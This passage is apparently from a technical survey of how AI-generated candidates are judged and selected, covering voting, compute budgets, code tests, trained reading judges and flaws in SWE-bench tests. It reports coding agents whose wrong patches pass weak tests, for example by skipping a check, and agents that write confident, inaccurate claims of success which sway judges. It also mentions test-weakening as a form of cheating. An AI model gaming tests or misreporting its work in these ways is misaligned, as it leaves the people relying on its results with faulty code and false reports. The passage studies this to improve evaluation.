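Adding a second generator has the same problem, which is why mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on MATH added so little coverage. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed in fewer than 5% of their attempts. Across the pairs of models Iyengar examined on MATH and CodeContests, treating the models as independent overstated the benefit of mixing by up to 7 points.

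A second generator helps if it does better on the problems that the first still fails after using the whole budget. Its average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it will help. Suppose generator A solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 1%, while B solves the first on 5% and the second on 20%. Ten attempts by A give average coverage of 55%, ten by B give 65%, and five by each give 83%. If B also solved the second problem on only 1% of attempts, the mixture would do slightly worse than A alone.

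Much larger pools also have blind spots. Iyengar looked at 175 agent systems that different teams had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Of the 500 bugs, 26 were not fixed by any system, and 67 were fixed by fewer than 5% of the systems.

### More candidates or more judging

With a fixed budget, every extra judgement means fewer candidates. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the trade-off for reasoning judges, which write nearly as much as the generator or more. If a judgement is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V judgements each cost

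C = S(1 + λV)

in units of one solution. The trained judge's analyses were twice as long as the solutions, so 32 judgements made each candidate 65 times as expensive as one without any.

Comparisons that leave out this cost flatter the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, 32 judgements per solution matched a majority vote over answers with a quarter as many solutions. With the judging included, the judge needed eight times the computation to match the vote. The pattern held for other models:

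| Generator and test | Computation to match the vote | Further gain, and computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

Voting is therefore the better choice when computation is limited, provided that different solutions can give the same answer. Its accuracy stops improving at around 128 solutions, and judging helps more on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority. On AIME 2024, a trained judge almost doubled the vote's accuracy, using 256 times the computation. On MATH, an untrained judge needed up to 16 times as much computation to do as well as a trained one.

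Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew with the compute budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of judgements per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore be about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgements of each.

Iyengar tested an adapted version of this rule against other fixed rules, using the eight judges and counting each judge call and each solution equally toward the budget. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

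| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split chosen from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Nine calls lost the most even on GPQA, where extra calls help, because they left too little money for candidates. In another test, with several generators and a simulated judge on MATH, the exponents lost 12 points. The adapted rule always used the strongest generator, even when the budget was too small to pay for a single attempt. Singhi and colleagues did not propose their exponents for choosing between generators, so this result is stronger evidence against extending the rule to that choice than against their finding.

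Iyengar's alternative is to label a pilot sample, measure the solve rates and the judges' error rates on it, and calculate the best split. The pilot in these tests had 32 attempts at each of half the problems. Labeling that many attempts may be worth doing for a system that will answer many similar questions, but it is hard to justify for only a handful of questions.

### Limiting what a judge may overrule

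If a judge adds little to a majority vote, a system could keep the vote's answer by default and let the judge replace it only under set conditions. *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, from August 2026, tests this with a 7-billion-parameter judge and four candidate answers per question from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The questions come from GSM8K and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

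On HotpotQA, the system returns the majority answer if it appears word for word in the retrieved documents. If it doesn't, the system checks the judge's preferred answer and then a newly derived one, and returns the first that appears. If none of the three appears, it returns the majority answer. On arithmetic, a model instead works out its own answer and checks it, and the system returns that answer whenever it can parse one.

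| Selection method | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge chooses freely | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

When the judge could choose freely, it beat the vote by one point on GSM8K and a third of a point on HotpotQA, both within the noise. The drop to 10% on the 30 new questions reflects only three fewer correct answers, three instead of six. Under the restricted rule, the system kept the majority answer on 22 of those questions, took the judge's choice on four and used a new answer on four. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

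The limits on the judge's authority explain only part of the improvement that the paper credits to them, because the restricted rule can also return answers that none of the four candidates gave. On GSM8K, the rule doesn't use the judge's preference, so the gain there comes from solving the problem again. The study also used only one judge, one set of candidates and weak generators, and the restricted rule's lead over the free judge isn't statistically clear on any test.

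Requiring a word-for-word match rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents and accepts wrong answers that happen to appear in them. To check whether such a rule helps, a developer can log every time it overrules the majority, then count how often it replaces a wrong answer with a right one and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

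## Judging code by running it

Execution-based judging runs candidate programs against tests, so it can catch a program that looks right but isn't. However, tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and the people and models who write tests make mistakes.

### How tests select a candidate

Programming problems often come with worked examples, which can serve as tests. A software project has its own test suite, which developers run after each change to check that existing features still work. That suite seldom covers behaviour a user has just requested, so a system may also have a model write new tests from the request.

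Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combined a project's own tests with model-written ones. Their agent produced 26 candidate patches (sets of edits to existing code) for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. They then selected one in four steps:

1. Run the project's existing tests on every patch, and keep only the patches that pass the most.
2. Have a second agent, trained for testing, explore the project and write ten new tests that cover varied inputs and edge cases.
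3. Run the new tests on the remaining patches and count how many each one passes.
4. Return the patch with the highest count, and break any tie by other means.

The simplest way to break a tie is to choose at random. In one version, Jain and colleagues instead added a model's score between 0 and 1 to the number of tests passed, so the score could decide a tie but couldn't outweigh a whole test.

A single attempt by the agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs. Selecting by tests alone raised this to 43.7%, and oracle selection would have reached 64.4%, so tests alone achieved just under a third of the possible gain.

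### Missed errors, ties and faulty tests

Suppose a function has to return the last n entries of a list, or the whole list if it has fewer than n entries. For the list [1, 2, 3] and n = 2, the answer is [2, 3]. A generator writes four candidates in Python, and the table shows their results on four tests that all use this list.

| Candidate | Code | n = 2, expects [2, 3] | n = 0, expects [ ] | n = 5, expects [1, 2, 3] | n = 0, wrongly expects [1, 2, 3] |
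|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `items[-n:]` | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| B | `items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C | `items[len(items) - n:]` | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | `items[:n]` | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Only B is correct. Candidate A looks natural and works when n is 2, because `items[-2:]` means "everything from the second-last entry onwards". But when n is 0, it returns the whole list instead of an empty one, because −0 is the same as 0. If the suite contains only the n = 2 test, A passes. That suite would miss the error even if A were the only candidate.

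Adding tests for n = 1 and n = 3 doesn't help, because A, B and C all pass them. The three candidates tie, and a random choice among them returns the correct one a third of the time. A test that every candidate fails, perhaps because the test misspells the function's name, doesn't help either.

The last column is a faulty test whose writer made the same mistake that is in A, so it passes A and fails the correct program. Together with the n = 2 test, it makes A the outright winner. Jain and colleagues call such tests toxic.

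A system can also compare candidates without knowing the right outputs, by running them all on the same inputs and grouping those that give the same outputs. This allows a majority vote even when no two programs have the same text. For each of the three values of n in the table, three of the four candidates give the same output, and only B agrees with the majority every time. If most candidates had used A's shortcut, the vote would have favoured a program with the bug. A 2022 method by Chen and colleagues, which Stroebl and colleagues list in their survey of judges, adds model-written tests and looks for agreement between them and the candidates.

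Ties are common. Jain and colleagues examined tests written by their own agent, by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by an earlier bug-fixing system. For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patch from the top-ranked wrong one. Many tests passed even on the unfixed code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the correct fix, mainly because the test code had errors.

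Toxic tests were rare, but for a small share of bugs they made up as much as 10% of the tests. That can affect which patch is selected when few tests are informative. If only two of ten tests separate two patches and one of those tests is toxic, each patch passes one of them and the patches tie. Newer models probably write better tests than these models did.

### Stronger generators write wrong programs that pass

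A test suite's false positive rate depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar used a much larger test suite to identify wrong HumanEval programs, and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false positive rate was strongly correlated with accuracy on a single attempt, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

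In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues were the first to report a strong link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, and Iyengar presents these results as a replication. But the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is higher for stronger models.

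A strong model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than a weak model's, even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right, and all of these pass the tests, along with 1.5% of the 900 wrong ones, or about 14. About 12% of the passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model gets 900 right, and all of these pass along with 31 of its 100 wrong ones, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

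The strong model is still the better choice here, but its higher false positive rate hurts on problems it finds hard. If it solves a problem on one attempt in ten and the false positive rate is 31%, at most 26% of the accepted programs will be correct, even if the judge accepts every correct program. With a 1.5% false positive rate, the maximum would be 88%.

The pattern probably occurs because a strong model makes smaller mistakes. Its wrong programs handle ordinary inputs but fail on an edge case, as candidate A does, while a weak model's wrong programs often fail the first test. Another possible explanation is that a strong model's few wrong programs come mostly from problems with poor tests.

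If a judge gives scores, users can adjust it for a stronger generator by raising the threshold for accepting an answer. Iyengar tested this on MATH-500 with 19 reward models and two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger generator more often than from the smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would give. The larger generator's answers had scored higher overall, whether right or wrong.

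A developer can't make pass/fail tests stricter by raising a threshold, because requiring a program to pass every test is already the strictest setting. A wrong program that passes them all gets the same results as a correct one, so the developer has to write harder tests to tell them apart.

### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from issues that developers resolved in open-source Python projects. The generator receives the issue report and the code but not the tests. Its patch counts as correct if it passes both the tests that the human fix made pass and the tests that already passed before it. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to tell good patches from bad ones in general.

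Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, they found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something else.

They then used a method called PatchDiff to compare each patch with the human fix. It traces which functions depend on the edited code and has a language model write tests for them, to find any that pass on one version and fail on the other. It runs each of these tests 20 times on both versions to exclude those with unstable results. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

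A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue report didn't specify the behaviour. They estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which had inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points. They counted none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be higher.

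One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. This happened only when automatic evaluation was switched off. The human fix corrected the faulty check, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. That removed the false error, but it also meant the library no longer caught coordinates that really were imaginary in that mode.

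*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 wrote tests from the issue report and the human fix, then added more for related lines of code that no test had run. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them. The final suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

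In one task, a program has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value, such as numbers, to text and would fail on those. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed edge cases.

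In a third audit, *SWE-Proof* (2026) had a model search for a test that the human fix passed but a passing patch failed. The table compares the results.

| Study | What counts against a passing patch | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | fails the project's full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | is wrong on inspection (estimate) | 11.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | fails the strengthened tests | 19.8% |
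| *SWE-Proof* | fails a new test that the human fix passes | 26.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | behaves differently from the human fix on a new test | 29.6% |

The studies used different agents, but much of the spread probably comes from what each study counted. *SWE-Proof* treats any such difference as evidence that the patch is wrong. That is a strong assumption, since Wang and colleagues couldn't settle many of the differences they found. Aleithan and colleagues had earlier checked 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong yet had passed, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

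These errors also affect the published results on selection. When Kwok and colleagues reported that their judge raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, they counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. A judge therefore gets no credit for rejecting a patch because of a real error that the tests miss.

The methods that found these errors all relied on the human-written fix, which doesn't exist yet when a user asks for a new one. A system could still help break ties by looking for inputs on which two candidates behave differently, but it would need another way to determine which output is right.

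### Tests that reject correct patches

Stricter tests can also reject valid patches. Yu and colleagues read through their new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests checked details specific to the human fix. They rewrote or removed those tests. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of valid patches rejected. Even with those 53 tasks left out, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches.

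The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the task didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
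- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task didn't ask for. One description covered a single issue, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to about 82 flawed tasks out of the benchmark's 500.

Extra attempts usually make up for false negatives, but they help much less if the tests reject every correct candidate that doesn't happen to use a name missing from the task description. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a judge ever rejects all correct solutions in practice, but the `get_annotation` test comes close to doing so.

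Such tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled it from a later release of the software. If a model has seen the human fix in training, its patch can pass when an equally good patch from another model fails.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Human reviewers found 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

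Others have since tried to repair or filter the benchmark. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a corrected version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a model rate the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100, and only 461 of the 731 tasks reached the required 80.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

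### What good tests leave out

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

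As a baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests wouldn't be merged. The maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for faults the tests had missed, such as breaking other code or not fixing the issue.

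The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as evidence of a basic limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Readability is hard to test because programs with the same outputs can differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain. Stroebl and colleagues scored HumanEval programs on naming, comments, and the length of lines and functions. For every model and measure, the wrong programs that passed the original tests were less readable than the correct ones. Preferring readable code might therefore help break ties.

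Security is also hard to test because an attacker can choose any input, including ones the test writer never considered. Yu and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may lack input validation or error handling, which could leave software open to attack.

Tests also can't show which behaviour is correct when nobody has specified it. One of the patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify was for a plotting library that crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file. The agent's patch removed the figure's link to its window before saving and didn't restore it on reloading, which is a common way to handle such a bug. The human fix kept the link working after reloading. The issue report didn't specify which behaviour the user wanted, so a test that required either one would add a requirement that wasn't in the report.

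## Judging code by reading it, and combining both methods

A model that reads a patch can score it without a working copy of the project, and it can distinguish between two patches that pass the same tests. But it has to predict what the code will do, and its predictions are often wrong.

### How a "yes" becomes a score

When an agent has tried to fix a bug, the judge usually reads the issue report, the patch and the agent's record of work. The record contains the commands the agent ran, their outputs and the agent's comments along the way. The prompt ends by asking whether the agent resolved the issue. The judge gives some probability to answering YES and some to answering NO, and the patch's score is

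score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.60 and NO has 0.20, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Kwok and colleagues use a finer version of the same idea, averaging over a 20-point scale.

To train such a judge, developers have agents try to fix many bugs and run tests on each attempt. They then fine-tune a model to answer YES for the attempts that passed and NO for the others. Jain and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge this way on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. Training still depends on running code, and the judge can learn the tests' mistakes.

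*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. It collected over 400,000 attempts from three models and trained on about 100,000 of them, after removing unfinished attempts and bugs that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those bugs might be unfair. Judges trained on fewer than about 5,000 attempts sometimes chose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, which is called over-optimisation. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 attempts improved selection only slightly, but it made the scores better calibrated, meaning that the share of correct patches among those scored 0.9 was closer to 90%.

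The judge also has to fit the whole record into its input. Raising the input limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of attempts it could score from 12.5% to 100%, and the accuracy of the selected attempts rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

### What reading judges achieve

Shum and colleagues compared their judge with earlier judges from three projects, Agentless, SWE-Gym and DeepSWE. For each bug in SWE-bench Verified, each judge chose among 32 attempts by two versions of the coding model Qwen3-Coder.

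| Judge | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | runs tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | runs tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | reads | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | reads | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | reads | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger generator, selecting with three of the four earlier judges gave worse results than a single attempt. The two that judge by reading had much less room for long records, which probably explains part of their weakness. SWE-RM also had the advantage of some training data from these same two generators. On solutions from OpenHands-LM-32B, which contributed no training data, SWE-RM led the next best judge by 4.2 points, compared with about seven in the table.

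The small judge that Qin and colleagues trained compares two short competition programs and is given no record of how the generator wrote them. In training, it received a reward of 1 for choosing a program that passed the tests, 0.5 for choosing one that failed and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. Most of the training problems were a poor match for those the judge would face, because they were older and easier and their solutions came from weaker models.

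The researchers therefore set aside a small collection of harder problems with solutions from stronger models. They gave a group of training problems more weight when learning from it improved the judge on this collection. Over ten runs, selected accuracy averaged 84.7% with weighting and 83.4% without it. Adding the small collection to the training data instead gave 82.8%. The gain from weighting was statistically significant, though with 131 test problems, each percentage point is only about one problem.

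On 63% of the test problems every candidate was correct, so any judge would have succeeded. Where the candidates included both correct and incorrect programs, the judge chose a correct one 90% of the time, compared with 53% for a random pick. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in the same way, was slightly better overall (86.3%) and equally good on the hardest problems. Judging the whole test cost about $106 with Sonnet and $0.23 with the small judge.

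### Combining tests with reading

In *R2E-Gym* (2025), Jain and colleagues had both kinds of judge choose from the same 26 patches per bug. As the number of patches grew, both judges improved quickly, then levelled off at almost the same point. A combination of the two kept improving, reaching 49.4% with 16 patches and 51.0% with 26.

| Selection from 26 patches | Bugs fixed | Share of the possible gain |
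|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% | – |
| Reading only | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests only | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |
| Oracle selection | 64.4% | 100% |

Tests alone added 9.3 points and reading alone added 8.4. Together they added 16.6, nearly the sum, so the two judges must have been correcting mostly different mistakes. The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores. It then selects by tests as before and breaks ties by adding the reading score to the number of new tests passed.

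This step protects against faulty tests. Suppose patches A and B each pass eight new tests and have reading scores of 0.30 and 0.85. Patch C is wrong but passes nine because one test has the same mistake, and its reading score is 0.05. Without this step, C wins with 9.05. If the step keeps only the two patches with the best reading scores, C is dropped and B wins with 8.85. Leaving out this step lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%. Using only the projects' existing tests lowered it to 47.4%, and replacing the agent's new tests with ones from Agentless lowered it to 48.8%.

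Adding tests can also help more than adding patches. In one comparison, going from 16 to 21 patches raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, and those runs were considerably cheaper.

Shum and colleagues combined the two signals into a reward for training a generator. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus its reading score, while a finished attempt that failed them earned only its reading score, so a failure could never earn more than a success. After training, the generator fixed 54.8% of bugs with one attempt, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone.

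Their experiments also show that judges with similar selection results can perform very differently in training. Two early judges improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first one's scores and collapsed with the second's. The second judge was much worse at ranking correct attempts above wrong ones across the whole range of scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest.

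### Code or the agent's account of it

When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on only the patches, without the agent's record, selection accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Since the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed, they concluded that the judge trained with the record relied heavily on other cues, especially the agent's comments.

They also examined a wrong patch to a mathematics library that the judge had accepted. Attention measures how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output. When the judge answered YES, the passages with the highest attention were the agent's own claims of success. One began "Great! The fix works." and another listed what the agent had supposedly done, including handling edge cases.

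This is a danger because an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will usually write a confident summary. But the drop to 37.6% doesn't prove that the judge relied mostly on the summary. The record also includes command results, and a test that the agent ran is good evidence about the patch. Another version of the judge, which seems to have kept the record but left out the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. If it did, the thoughts added only 1.4 points, and most of the record's value came from the commands and their outputs. High attention to a passage doesn't show that the passage changed the verdict either. A more direct test would be to rewrite the agent's claims, leave the patch and outputs unchanged, and see whether the score changed.

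A developer could keep the outputs and remove the comments, but an agent also chooses which tests to run and may run only easy ones.

### Criteria written after inspecting the project

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) hides the agent's entire record from the judge. To make up for the lost information, a second agent explores the project before any judging and writes a list of criteria for a good fix. The criteria cover whether the patch changes the right code and little else, does what the issue asks, avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and should run properly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.

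The judge then reads the issue, the criteria and one patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 3, 3, 2 and 1 and the patch fails only the criterion with weight 2, it scores 7/9, or 0.78.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria and GPT-5 applied them to 16 patches per bug from each of two generators. All the judges in the table saw only the final patches, not the records.

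| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model scores the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Criteria written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Access to the project made the criteria more specific. With only the issue, the model wrote a criterion requiring a change to "the kbd role implementation file", but after searching the code, it included the names of the class and the file. Removing this access lowered the score by 4.0 points with the first generator and 1.4 with the second.

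The choice of model mattered more for writing criteria than for applying them. With the second generator, accuracy was about 54% using criteria from the best models and about 43% using criteria from Qwen3-32B. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered accuracy only from 54.2% to 52.6%.

Criteria can also be too specific. A list that names one function penalises a good fix made somewhere else, much as a narrow test does. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. These percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 had also applied the criteria, so it was partly reviewing its own work. One low-scoring patch missed the root cause of a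 crash in a plotting library. The library had crashed because a function received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. The patch stopped the crash by returning an empty box whenever the renderer was missing, but it didn't deal with the cause.

### Hard checks first, softer scores second

A simpler combination uses basic checks to remove broken programs and then ranks the rest. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, November 2026) tested this on 25 Python tasks that require programs to be both correct and secure. Each of eight candidates must be valid Python, load without an error and run once on sample inputs. The system then scores the remaining candidates on several softer measures, including test results, a scan for security flaws and the opinions of three model judges. It converts each measure to a value p between 0 and 1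 and adds up w × log p, where w is the measure's weight. A value close to zero on any measure therefore lowers the total sharply.

The table shows the average joint score for correctness and security, from 0 to 1.

| Generator | First candidate | Selected candidate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 0.529 | 0.639 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.630 | 0.750 | 0.120 |
| Codestral-22B | 0.662 | 0.757 | 0.095 |
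| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.013 |

The method helped least when the first candidate was already good. Ramesh and Huang found a similar trend in robot planning and question answering, where selection occasionally made a strong generator's results slightly worse.

The gains on code are probably larger than a user would see. The softer measures include the share of the benchmark's own correctness and security tests that a program passes, so the judge could use much of the information that determines the final score. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the security score alone rose from 0.66 to 0.94, but the system returned no program on 16% of the tasks and counted each of those as secure. The joint score counts a missing program as zero, so it doesn't have this problem.

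Having a separate model adjust the weights of the softer measures for each task didn't help. Equal weights did as well or better for three of the four generators, because programs that passed the basic checks had similar scores on the other measures. On 150 competition problems, programs chosen by test results alone passed more hidden tests than those chosen by the full mixture, 67.6% versus 65.6% for one generator and 60.1% versus 58.7% for the other. Adding a weak judge to a strong one can therefore make selection worse if the weak judge does more than break ties.

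### The right threshold depends on the number of attempts

Iyengar applied a threshold of 0.5 to the reading scores from *R2E-Gym*. With a single attempt, this lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the threshold rejected 23% of the correct patches.

With more attempts, a stricter threshold pays off. Suppose a generator fixes a bug on 30% of its attempts. A lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct patches and 50% of wrong ones, while a strict threshold accepts 75% and 20%. The success formula then gives these chances of returning a correct patch:

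| Attempts | No judge | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 44.1% | 51.6% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 44.9% | 61.6% |

The best choice moves from no judge to the lenient threshold and then to the strict one, as it did with Iyengar's real patches.

Returning the top-scored patch requires no threshold. With one attempt, this method accepts whatever the generator produced, and it becomes more selective as attempts increase. In Iyengar's data, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16. That comparison counts returning nothing as a failure. If a wrong patch is worse than none, the system still needs a threshold, because one patch will be top-scored even when all of them are bad.

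A single threshold also treats bugs unequally, because the judge is more lenient on easy ones. A correct patch scores higher than a wrong one 79% of the time when both are picked at random from the whole benchmark, and 75% of the time when both are for the same bug. Ranking results that pool all the bugs, such as Shum and colleagues', may therefore overstate how well a judge can choose between patches for one bug.

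### Cost, errors and requirements

Whether tests or reading works better depends largely on the quality of the tests. The two were about equal in *R2E-Gym*, and reading did better in both later comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, where agents had to write tests for unfamiliar projects. On competition problems, where good tests already existed, test results were the best guide. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining their criteria with agent-written tests worked better than using either alone. The costs below come from their experiment, which used 16 patches per bug. The last cost is the sum of the other two.

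| | Running tests | Reading | Combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per bug | $0.52, mostly for writing the tests | $0.29, mostly for writing the criteria | about $0.81 |
| Typical error | accepts a fault that no test covers, or can't separate patches that pass the same tests | accepts a wrong patch that looks right or comes with a confident account | accepts a fault that the tests miss and that also looks right |
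| What it needs | a working copy of the project, and tests that correct patches pass and wrong ones fail | thousands of test-labelled attempts to train a judge, or a strong model to write criteria | everything in the other two columns, and a rule for when they disagree |

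## Judging proofs and open-ended answers

A judge can run a program, but it has to read a proof written in ordinary language or an answer to a medical question.

### Why a correct final answer doesn't make a proof

Suppose the task is to find the largest possible value of some quantity, and the answer is 12. A candidate solution gives a case that reaches 12 but doesn't show that no larger value is possible. A judge that only compares final answers accepts it anyway. If the task is instead to prove a given statement, every candidate ends with that statement, so comparing the endings can't distinguish a good proof from a bad one.

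A judge of written proofs has to check that each step follows from earlier ones and that the argument covers every case. It also has to decide which gaps matter, because mathematicians routinely leave out steps their readers can fill in. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to report a gap if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it by standard methods.

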